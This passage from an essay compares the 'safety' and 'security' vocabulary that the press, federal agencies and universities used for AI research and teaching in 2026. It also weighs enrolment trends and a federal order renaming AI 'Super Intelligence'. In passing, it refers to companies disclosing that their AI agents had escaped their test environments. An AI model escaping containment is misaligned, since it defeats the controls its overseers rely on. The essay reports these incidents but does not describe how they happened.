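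ABC News paraphrased Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, as saying that there is no standard way to test how "safely" AI agents act. Its direct quotes from him contain neither "safety" nor "security". Kapoor explained that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

### Two vocabularies

The press used "safety" for federal and university work that the people responsible for it had described in terms of security.

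| Subject | Official or university wording | Press wording |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements, May | "National security testing" | Axios: the White House "pivots toward safety" |
| UT San Antonio's grant, September | Attacks, defences, vulnerabilities | Clayton: "AI safety research and training" |
| New courses, autumn | "Secure AI" at Carnegie Mellon | Geller: "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI cybersecurity" |
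| Advice on misbehaving agents, October | "Joint Cybersecurity Information" | TechRadar: "AI safety playbook" |
| The federal testing centre, November | "Security", never "safety" | ABC News: "center for AI safety" |

Journalists may use "safety" because readers understand it as a general word for protection from both accidental and deliberate harm. With this usage, a search of news headlines for "AI safety" and the names of universities would show the term becoming more common again in the autumn of 2026, even if no university had changed its own wording.

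The table also shows that members of the public, and perhaps students, were asking for "safety", while federal officials, who pay for much of the research, were asking for "security" and "control". Carnegie Mellon's certificate and the San Antonio project match the officials' vocabulary, but both come from people who already worked in computer security, so they would probably have used the same words under any government.

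### Why 2026 is a weak test

A group can return to the "safety" label only if it dropped it, and some, such as Stanford's Center for AI Safety, never did. The closest case is Carnegie Mellon's AIMSEC, which had moved "safe" lower in its list of aims by January 2026. If its next description put the word first again while NIST was still paying for it, that would count against the idea that groups follow their sponsors' wording, because NIST has not gone back to "safety". Donors also provide little test of that idea, because some philanthropies kept asking for safety research throughout, as Schmidt Sciences did with the "Safety Science" award that helped to fund Lin and colleagues.

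The period is also too short to judge the incidents' effect on universities. Four months passed between the summer's first disclosure and the reports of early November, and universities usually take longer than that to approve a degree or rename a centre. NSF typically spends several months reviewing a proposal, so the San Antonio team almost certainly wrote its application before the summer. Carnegie Mellon announced its certificate about a month after the Hugging Face attack and had probably been planning it for some time.

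Universities were already offering more such courses for other reasons. Federal sponsors had been encouraging them to teach AI security before any company disclosed that its agents had escaped. Nestler, El-Sheikh and colleagues describe the CyberAI Programs of Study, which NSF sponsored and educators developed with the National Security Agency's network of cybersecurity centres. One co-author, Patrick Tague, is at Carnegie Mellon, so people there were thinking about how to teach AI and cybersecurity together before the incidents. The Illinois Institute of Technology's plan for a similar programme, *Designing SecureAI Curriculum for National Security Needs*, appeared early in 2026.

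Demand for all kinds of AI classes was rising too. *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a graduation requirement at Purdue, an AI minor at Virginia Commonwealth University and a certificate in music and AI at Northwestern. Enrolment in computer and information science at four-year institutions fell by more than 8% in the year to spring 2026, as job postings for software developers dropped. Jobs in security look better. Campus cites a federal projection that employment of information security analysts will grow by 29% between 2024 and 2034. A department that had lost programming students would have had good reason to offer a course on AI security even if no agent had left its test environment. Separating the effect of the incidents from the effect of the job market would require enrolment figures for AI security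 courses and for other new AI courses over the same months.

The order on "Super Intelligence" could be a clearer test of whether universities follow their sponsors. "Security" often describes robustness research accurately, so a group may adopt the word for that reason alone. But researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more capable than people, as TechRadar points out. A robustness group that started calling its experiments on today's chatbots "SI security" would have little reason to do so except to please the government.

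The test would work only for text that a group writes freely. Trump ordered the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting, according to Tom's Hardware. He also gave his science adviser 60 days to settle on a federal definition of the new term, according to Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. If NSF extends the rule to grant applications, "SI" in a project title will reveal as little about the applicants' views as the compulsory "Safety Plan" did in 2023.
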